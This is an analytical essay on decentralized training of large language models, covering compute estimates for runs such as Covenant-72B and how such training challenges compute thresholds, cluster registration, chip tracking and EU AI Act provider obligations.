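The lower limit comes from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Over 100 days, that would be

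2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or roughly the training compute of GPT-4's generation of models.

Those computers probably could not have trained such a model. By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on 20 tokens per parameter, so 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would suit a model with about 420 billion parameters. The parameters and AdamW's running averages would take up about 4.2 terabytes, which would fill at least 130 gaming cards with 32 GB each. Folding@home never had to split anything this way, because each computer works on its own simulation and a slow connection delays only that piece of the work. The project's peak also came in early 2020, when its research on COVID-19 gave volunteers an unusually good reason to take part. A language model might not attract the same support.

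The upper limit on the size of volunteer training is based on Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the same amount would pay for an AI data center that uses about a gigawatt of power, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This comparison covers only money. Bitcoin's specialized chips cannot train a language model, so contributors would have to buy new hardware. The comparison also holds only if $30 billion buys as much useful compute spread across thousands of places as it does in one data center, where the chips have plenty of memory and fast links. Contributors may also have less incentive than Bitcoin miners, who earn coins they can sell at once, because a finished model may not earn anything. Checking a training update is also much harder than checking a miner's result, which anyone can do almost instantly.

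The table compares these amounts with Covenant-72B. The last column uses the $50 an hour that Cruz gives for renting one Covenant-72B contributor's equipment.

| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Contributors needed for 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 | 14 | $1.7 million |
| Lower regulatory amount | 10²⁵ | 21 | 290 | $35 million |
| Folding@home's peak for 100 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 | 610 | $73 million |
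| Higher regulatory amount | 10²⁶ | 208 | 2,900 | $350 million |
| AI hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6,250 | 87,000 | $10 billion |

These costs are minimums, because they leave out rejected updates and assume that a large run is as efficient as a small one. Even so, $350 million is little more than 1% of what Bitcoin miners have invested. A 10²⁶ run is conceivable if contributors expect to profit, but it seems unlikely to happen through donations.

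### The cost of more copies

Adding contributors makes each one's work less useful. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this for DiLoCo by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four or eight copies. The final loss roughly followed

L = 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight raises the loss by 2.4%. To make up for this, the model needs about 28% more parameters and correspondingly more text, or 1.6 times as much compute in total.

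Epoch AI extends its similar factor of 1.5 to 10,000 copies. Since 10,000 is 8 multiplied by itself about 4.43 times, the factor becomes

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

so such a run would need six times as much compute as a data center for the same result. The formula from Charles and colleagues gives almost nine.

Both figures are extrapolated a long way, from eight copies to 10,000, and may be too pessimistic for large models. Compared with ordinary data parallelism, training with eight copies raised the loss by 3.9% for the smallest model but only 1.1% for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Charles and colleagues also trained a 10-billion-parameter model, but with at most four copies, which raised the loss by 0.3%.

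Batch size is another obstacle. In the experiments, the best total batch grew roughly with the cube root of the number of copies. If that trend continued, 10,000 copies together should process only about 23 times as much text per step as one copy. Each copy would then have very little to compute between exchanges and would spend more of its time communicating. The organizer could give every copy a full batch instead, but much of the extra computation would be wasted.

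The forecast also leaves out the compute needed to check contributors' work. Epoch AI lists trust among the challenges but does not expect it to ultimately prevent large runs. That may be right, but if every job needed two contributors running Verde's slower software, less than a third of the compute would count toward training. An organizer trying to build the largest possible model therefore has a reason to choose weaker checks.

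### Home graphics cards and rented servers

A run with a few powerful contributors avoids much of this loss. Each Covenant-72B contributor could hold the whole model and train on its own for 20 minutes. An organizer can enlarge such a run without adding copies of the model by asking each contributor for more chips.

Home cards have to share a model through a pipeline, and then the connections matter at every step. In a model as wide as Covenant-72B, the activations for one 2,048-token sequence contain

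2,048 × 8,192 numbers × 16 bits ≈ 268 million bits

A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second takes about 4.5 seconds to send the activations to the next stage, and sending the gradients back takes just as long. Pluralis's 100-fold compression would cut each transfer to less than 0.05 seconds, so bandwidth may be manageable.

Reliability is harder to fix. If a model needs 130 cards and each is available 99% of the time, all of them are available at once only 27% of the time. The organizer needs spare copies of every stage and has to keep them synchronized. A rented server costs more than a gaming card that somebody already owns, but it is usually on, and servers of the same type work at the same speed.

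### Growth during 2026

If the compute used by the largest decentralized run grew 20-fold a year, it would reach about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March, used an amount of compute within the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier runs. Orion-100B used far less before Macrocosmos stopped it. These two runs give no sign that the earlier growth is continuing, though a larger run may be under way and one year is a short period to judge by.

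The trillion-parameter model that Teutonic announced would have put growth ahead of the trend. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 3,500 contributors like Covenant-72B's running for 100 days. A design that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need much less compute, so the parameter count alone is a poor guide to the size of the run.

The starting point for 2026 may also have been lower than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about a 300th of the speed of a leading data center. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. But the model was already training when Epoch AI published its estimate in late December, more than two months before Covenant AI announced that it was finished. The reported settings imply a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, at which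 training would take around 80 days. Epoch AI may have used the chips' maximum speed. By the lower figure, a leading data center was more than 4,000 times as fast as the network.

### What 10²⁶ FLOP buys

In December 2026, Anthropic gave a reason to doubt that the frontier is a matter of size, as all these comparisons assume. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gives figures on how its models had improved. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's detailed account of Kaplan's article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in the future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

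So Covenant-72B was at most 208 times smaller than most of these models, rather than 1,000 times. Anthropic's largest models may still have used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov points out on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic's figure includes post-training, so it is not low because the company moved compute to that later stage. Other companies may need more compute for the same result. They usually keep such numbers secret, and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

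A group of volunteers would need more than 10²⁶ FLOP to build a Claude model, because developers also use a lot of compute for generating training data and for experiments to find out what works. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the price in the table, that would rent the equipment for nearly thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

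But the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k · log F + b

The number k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

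e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Three years at this rate would reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 216. A run the size of Covenant-72B could then match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, even if decentralized training did not grow at all. The estimate is very uncertain because the yearly factor depends heavily on which models were used to measure it, and its possible values range from 1 to 50.

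Covenant-72B itself gained far less efficiency. LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, scored about as well before fine-tuning and took 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Covenant-72B came out more than two and a half years later and needed 1.8 times less compute. If efficiency had improved sixfold each year, it would have needed about 90 times less. The comparison is rough, because the tests measure basic knowledge and miss much of what newer methods improve, but it suggests that volunteers do not automatically train as efficiently as the leading companies.

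Decentralized training alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute. Covenant-72B was a conventional model trained mostly on ordinary web text, so outdated methods may explain more of the difference than slow connections do.

### Whether volunteers can get the same methods and data

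Anthropic guards its methods closely. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can rediscover methods or learn them from companies that publish more, but usually only after a delay.

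Some methods may also help small runs very little. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help more as training compute grows. In one hypothetical example, a technique saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this effect, so they assumed that gains are the same at every scale. If Davidson is right, a run the size of Covenant-72B would benefit less than their average suggests.

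Volunteers can download good web text, as Covenant AI did, but much of the recent progress in AI came from training after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, according to 机器之心. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments in which its models practice tasks, and volunteers would have to build their own or find public ones.

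Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many computers than pretraining because much of the work is generating answers, which contributors can do separately with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. More than 800 machines took part in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, where generating answers used four times as much compute as training on them. Such a project has to guard against poisoned answers like those Blagoev and colleagues tested.

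INTELLECT-2 also started from QwQ-32B, a finished model that Alibaba had released for anyone to use. Starting from such a model is probably the cheapest way for volunteers to get a capable one, because the developer has already paid for the pretraining. The compute used in the volunteers' own run would then be a poor measure of what the resulting model can do.

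## Effects on compute-based regulation

Regulators use training compute to decide which models need oversight, even though it measures capability imperfectly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would rather limit capability directly, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Developers can estimate compute in advance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds that outsiders can check the figure afterwards and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies from oversight. It recommends using a threshold only as a filter that triggers a closer look.

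Compute also depends on physical things that governments can find and control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute as quantifiable, detectable (large runs need buildings and a lot of power), and excludable (governments can deny some buyers advanced chips). Few companies are involved in producing the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them.

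Decentralized training needs at least as many chips as ordinary training, so its main effect is to make training harder to detect. The chips no longer have to be in a large building that a satellite can photograph. Kryś and colleagues worry that developers could split a run to stay under reporting limits, that governments could lose track of who is training what, and that it might be impossible to switch a run off. How serious these problems are depends on whether a rule applies to models, clusters or chips.

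### Thresholds for models

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including fine-tuning and generating training data. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since August 2, 2026.

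California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports to the government above the same threshold, and above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²².

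| Rule | Status | Threshold in FLOP | Covenant-72B's compute as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ | 4.8% |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | 0.48% |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10²⁶ | 0.48% |
| Draft treaty, ban | Proposed | 10²⁴ | 48% |
| Draft treaty, approval | Proposed | 10²² | 4,800% |

The draft treaty would require US and Chinese inspectors to be physically present at the training facility and to approve the run in writing. Covenant-72B had no single training facility that inspectors could have visited.

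Splitting a training run across many computers does not exempt it from a compute threshold, because the operations still add up to the same total, but that total is harder to find out. Ansari points out that no authority in the EU, the US or the UK has an independent technical way to verify the figures that developers report. A developer with one data center can lie too, but investigators know which site to inspect. The organizer of an open run often publishes the model's size and the amount of training text, and anyone can estimate the compute from these.

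The EU's threshold may change. France and Germany want a higher one, and the Commission can set it without new legislation (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A higher threshold would put volunteer projects even further below it. But the Commission may itself designate models as posing systemic risk, according to its guidelines (copy hosted by PPC Land 2025). That power could matter for volunteers who start from a capable finished model and add little compute. The draft treaty covers this case with a separate ban on further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.

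### Splitting a run among cloud companies

Some proposals would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. A customer could avoid this by renting a smaller amount from each of several companies. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting requirements. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Methods like DiLoCo make this splitting more practical.

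Cloud companies could detect some of this splitting by sharing information about their customers. That would work less well for a run like Covenant-72B if its contributors rented their servers separately. Each contributor would be a different customer with a modest order, and nobody would have split the run to evade a rule.

### Registration of clusters

Executive Order 14110 also required reports on large clusters. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the requirement applied to single data centers with 100-gigabit networking and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. A training run spread across many smaller sites would not have triggered the requirement, however large their combined capacity.

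The draft treaty sets the limit more than 6,000 times lower, at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep any larger cluster in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a single cluster just below the limit could hardly break the ban. Twenty such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks.

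The draft tries to prevent this by also counting chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". As written, this covers every decentralized run above the limit. Most contributors to Covenant-72B would have needed to register even without this rule, since eight B200 chips are equivalent to about 18 H100s. The 1,700 gaming cards in Pluralis's run might together count as a covered cluster, but they would be harder to regulate because inspectors would have to find them in individual homes.

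Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. Covenant-72B's contributors had only about 200 chips between them in an average round, few enough that they might have been hard to find even in one building.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that if developers can pool small clusters, authorities must monitor those too, which could require "very invasive monitoring". Much of the burden would then fall on people who have nothing to do with AI training. Better technology for inspecting declared clusters doesn't solve this problem. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering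 and leaving a cluster, but leaves undeclared chips out of scope.

### Chip tracking

A chip registry records who owns each chip, wherever it is. It is harder to evade than a rule about large clusters, because dividing chips among many sites does not change how many someone has bought. A registry works better if governments can verify where the chips are. A chip could send a signed reply to a server at a known location, and the delay would put an upper limit on the distance between them. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away.

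Ansari considers registries and software-based location checks feasible in the near term. Built-in switches that would let an authority disable chips still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Most chips already in use would lack these mechanisms, and so would ordinary gaming cards unless the rules covered those too.

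Owners can also tamper with their chips, which already makes trusted hardware unreliable for checking contributors. Ansari argues that regulators can tolerate some tampering if it costs more than compliance or leaves evidence for an inspector. That standard is reasonable for a company with thousands of chips but less helpful when thousands of people have one each.

### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Kryś and colleagues argue that such controls still matter, because low-communication training changes how people can use chips without reducing how many they need. The companies and countries with the most chips keep their advantage, and they can adopt any useful method that volunteers invent. Fast memory also remains expensive and accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

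Controls on network equipment are more vulnerable. Ansari cites a warning that their value is "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training may now need only a hundredth as much bandwidth between chips as before. Kryś and colleagues suggest paying more attention to memory speed and the links inside a server, which remain important however far apart the servers are.

Export controls also cannot stop people in a restricted country from joining a permissionless training run. Those people can contribute with whatever chips they have and download the finished model if the organizer publishes it. Export controls can still limit how much compute these participants contribute.

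### The cost of a hidden run

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated the cost of secretly training a large model on clusters too small to require registration. In his scenario, one well-funded developer buys all the chips and divides them among sites that each stay within the draft treaty's limit. The sites have 100-megabit connections, and the authorities are looking for them. Unlike the organizer of a volunteer project, this developer controls every site, so it doesn't need robust aggregation or checks against cheating, but it has to pay for everything.

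The simulated developer can train for up to 740 days. This comes from a formula for the longest run that makes sense before a later run with better technology would overtake it:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow these to 6%, 50% and 3%, which gives

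T = 1 ÷ (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.03 years

At present growth rates, the limit would be only about 4.5 months.

The simulator then estimates how much of the work is useful:

local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

The factor η (eta) covers losses from spreading the work. Exchanging updates infrequently loses 2–10% and compressing them loses about 1%, but averaging many copies can waste up to 85%. Splitting one copy of the model across several sites in a pipeline adds a further loss. The factor χ (chi) covers the effect of memory limits at each site, which force the developer to train a smaller model on more text than would be ideal. A data center could get the same quality with less compute.

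The table gives the results. The number of operations performed follows from dividing the local-equivalent compute by η.

| Target in FLOP | Operations performed | Local-equivalent compute | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
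| 10²⁶ (SB 53) | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The thresholds count operations performed, so a developer could cross the higher two for less than these amounts, but the resulting models would be worse than is usual for that much compute. The $3.8 billion run would produce a model about as good as one that a data center could train with a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman thinks this adjustment is too harsh for moderately overtrained models, which developers often prefer because small models are cheaper to run. The costs exclude buildings, electricity and staff.

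### How far to trust the estimates

The simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Rahman extrapolates from these by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. He raised the simulator's assumed compression after comparing it with Covenant-72B, which compressed its updates much more than he had originally assumed possible.

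The estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore the most reliable, since a training run of that size needs only about twice Covenant-72B's compute and very few copies. The estimate for 10²⁶ is much less reliable. Under more pessimistic assumptions about compressed activations, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by 49%. Rahman considers it well established that a hidden developer could cross the thresholds, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the exact numbers above 10²⁶.

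The simulator assumes, in the evader's favor, that there is enough good text without repetition, that every site finishes on time, and that the developer is willing to risk discovery for two years. Rahman writes that six months would also be enough to exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins. That can't be true of the cheapest setups in the table, which need the full two years to reach their targets and would need at least four times as much hardware to finish in six months.

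The EU AI Act and SB 53 regulate models and do not require anyone to register a cluster of 16 H100s, so a developer who wanted to evade them today would have no cluster-size limit to stay under. The developer would also have trouble selling the model in Europe without attracting the European Commission's attention. The estimates for 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP are therefore most relevant to a future in which governments require small clusters to be registered and a developer wants to use a powerful model secretly.

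### Rahman's countermeasures

Rahman rated six possible responses by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
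| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A registry works well because a distributed run needs more chips than a data center would. Whistleblower programs benefit because many people are needed to install and maintain equipment across many sites, and any of them could report it. Rahman models these programs on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Such a program would be much less useful against a foreign state, whose employees are harder to reach.

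The memory limit would require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips were slower. This would reduce the size of the model that an unregistered site could hold. Rahman estimates that the limit would make a 10²⁵ FLOP training run about 50% more expensive and require about five times as many sites for the same quality. He presents the limit as an amendment to the draft treaty, but a version of the draft already includes it.

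Inspectors could learn about a whole network from a single site, but Rahman recommends visiting all the suspected sites at the same time, because some training methods continue when a site disconnects. Ordinary financial investigations would also help, since it is hard to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips unnoticed.

Slowing internet connections to 10 megabits per second would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But governments would have to slow everyone's connection, which Rahman rejects as politically unacceptable.

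Most of these measures would work differently against volunteers. Financial investigators would have no large purchase to find, and whistleblowers would have little to reveal about a training run whose organizers recruit in public. The memory limit is meant for specialized AI chips and would not cover most gaming cards. A registry could identify contributors with data-center servers, but there would probably be too many people with one card each to inspect.

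### Ball's argument and the replies

In late 2024, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that thresholds would not last. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small developers. If regulators raise it, they miss smaller models that have become just as capable through better methods. Splitting up a run adds another difficulty, because evaders can use a published limit on anonymous compute rental to work out how small to make each part.

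Ball was mostly considering training across several data centers, and was unsure whether it would work across different companies' facilities or different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B and Pluralis's run have since shown that training can work across computers with many owners, and other experiments have mixed types of chips, though all of these runs were far below the frontier. Ball advises governments more broadly to prepare for powerful AI to spread, since attempts to control it could drive development "into the dark". A reader objected in a comment on the *Hyperdimensional* article that the problem is worse than Ball suggests, because nearly every enforceable approach to AI governance depends on controlling chips.

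Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* was more reassuring. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies owned enough data-center capacity for frontier training, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' purchases and have cloud providers share information. The article also argued that connecting secret sites would require large, visible fiber-optic construction projects. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model across ordinary computers.

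Rahman's model challenges the point about fiber, since its sites use ordinary internet connections, but it supports the point about money. A hidden run at 10²⁶ FLOP would cost billions of dollars, which few organizations have. A run at the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $1.6 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Whether spread-out training undermines compute regulation therefore depends heavily on how low the threshold has to be. If better methods keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model requires, regulators will have to lower the threshold, which will move them from the case Heim and Pilz describe toward the one Rahman warns about.

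Transformer's article also cautioned that a shift toward reinforcement learning, which is easier to distribute than pretraining, could make developers harder to track. This risk matters more in 2026, now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pretraining.

Ansari describes a more radical objection from Milton Mueller, who considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require control over distributed computing in general. Mueller underestimates how specialized the hardware is. Few people own eight B200 chips, and a registry of such servers would not need to cover laptops.

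### Finding an open run

A permissionless run is easier to find than a secret one. Its organizer has to advertise for contributors and let strangers download the software and the current model. The Covenant-72B run also recorded its participants' identities on a public blockchain and kept their updates in storage that other participants could read. A regulator could have joined by spending about $50 an hour on server rental, followed the training, and tested the model long before it was finished.

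It is much harder to identify the contributors, because a blockchain identity does not reveal a name or a country. In Rahman's scenario, the authorities struggle to find the run, but once they do, they have only one owner to investigate. Whitelisted runs are easier in both respects, because the organizer knows whom it approved.

A group could also train privately, with invited contributors and no announcement, but it would lose the main advantage of an open run, which is that anyone can add computing power. Each new member could also inform on the group.

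Training in public helps oversight only if someone monitors the runs. None of the thresholds in force would have required a report on Covenant-72B, and a regulator that waits for reports could miss a larger run even if it were public. Regularly estimating the compute of announced runs would take very little effort.

### Shutting down a run

A regulator that finds a run may still be unable to stop it. Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about a peer-to-peer network whose contributors coordinate without a central server and replace members who leave. If an authority ordered one participant to stop, the others could continue. The draft treaty lets its technical body pause a run that shows worrying capabilities, but such a network would have no operator to carry out the order.

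Existing runs are easier to stop. Covenant-72B relied on one leading validator, one storage company and one organizer, so an authority would have had obvious places to intervene. But shutting down the organizer may not stop a run for long. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, community members restarted its subnets without it. Contributors could do the same if a government shut down an organizer, although they would also have to find a new source of rewards.

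Contributors who each hold the whole model can keep a copy and continue training later. In a pipeline run, each contributor holds only some of the layers, so the run can lose layers altogether if the contributors who hold them leave. An authority that could identify those contributors could stop the run by forcing them out, unless copies of their layers were saved elsewhere.

Kryś and colleagues point out that publishing a model's parameters does not by itself let everyone use it on a large scale. Large-scale use still requires specialized chips, which are mostly in data centers, where governments can intervene. A network that let volunteers run models together would weaken this safeguard too, and several groups are working on such networks.

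### A check on concentrated power

Supporters of decentralized training see the difficulty of controlling it as part of its purpose. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that the scarcity of compute gives governments a way to regulate AI but also concentrates its production in a few companies. Training on ordinary computers "attacks this bottleneck directly", because networks of smaller participants could then build capable models. If this spread power more widely, it would also weaken regulation that depends on compute being scarce.

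Strong regulation also concentrates power. Ansari warns that established companies could use compute rules to keep out competitors, that oppressive governments could misuse chip registries, and that remote control over chips would favor the few states that produce them. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions and refuse approval for a training run anywhere. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the current race toward superintelligence creates more.

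Kryś and colleagues see other benefits in decentralization. Communities could own models jointly and adapt them to local needs, and people could contribute private data without handing it to a company. Countries could cooperate while keeping their data within their borders. A collectively owned model might also keep people from depending economically or politically on a few providers.

The same openness would give dangerous capabilities to anyone who wanted them. It would not reassure people who fear that a single misused or uncontrollable model could cause a catastrophe. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging the additional risk from decentralization, without saying whether decentralization is good or bad overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if volunteers stay well behind the leading companies and society can develop defenses in time.

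Volunteer projects that stay well behind the leading AI companies may not limit those companies' power much, because the companies can copy the volunteers' methods and apply them with far more chips. Decentralized projects can also concentrate power internally. For Covenant-72B, one company chose the training text and handled the software and final tuning.

Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to concentrated AI for an October 2026 Decentralization Research Center report. They concluded that these alternatives can be useful without matching the frontier. They also found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist everywhere else. If they are right, people can reduce their dependence on the largest companies by running and adapting existing models, without pretraining a rival to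 the best ones.

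## Who is legally answerable for the model

When a company trains a model in its own data center, it also chooses the text, tests the result and releases it, so regulators and injured people know whom to approach. A decentralized run divides this work among an organizer, validators, contributors and whoever publishes the finished weights (the model's parameters). Lawmakers mostly wrote rules about training compute with a single company in mind, and how well those rules fit anyone else depends on how they define the responsible party.

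### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. This is a person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. The definition does not depend on who owned the training computers or where they were.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B used almost five times that amount, while INTELLECT-1 used less, at about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

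According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can request
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training text
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

The Commission's guidelines address joint projects in only one example. If a collaborative or consortium has a model developed for it by different people and places it on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider. The collaborative itself might be the provider, and the Commission would decide case by case. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) adds that the answer depends on the facts and the contracts. A permissionless run may have software that anyone can download but no contracts.

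Supplying a model counts as placing it on the market only if it is done as part of a commercial activity. Free downloads can qualify, and the Commission's guidelines include uploading a model to a public repository as an example. A few hobbyists who give away a model might fall outside the definition, but a company that gives one away to attract customers, or to raise the price of a token it owns, probably would not. The guidelines do not cover tokens, and they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

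### The open-source exemption

Providers do not need the documentation or the EU representative if they release the model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training text. The license must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, so a license that bans commercial use does not qualify. Providers also lose the exemption if they charge for access or host the model only on a website with paid advertisements. Paying contributors is not charging for access, so rewards like those in Covenant-72B should be compatible with the exemption unless people need the project's tokens to use the model.

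The exemption ends completely if a model poses systemic risk, which regulators presume above 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of a volunteer-trained model this large would have to estimate the total compute to within 30% before pretraining began, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run would cross the threshold. Both duties fit an open run badly because its organizer cannot know how many people will join. Covenant-72B, for example, attracted fewer participants than its organizers expected.

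The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. In a permissionless run with data parallelism, every contributor has a copy of the model by design, and the infrastructure is on the contributors' premises. An organizer could not avoid these obligations by describing each contributor's copy as a separate small model, because the guidelines add up the compute used to train all the weights that are averaged.

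### People who modify a model

Volunteers may continue training a finished model or take over an abandoned run. In the Commission's view, they become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B, that would be

4.8 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

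Anyone whose modification exceeds this level has to document only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, they take on all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

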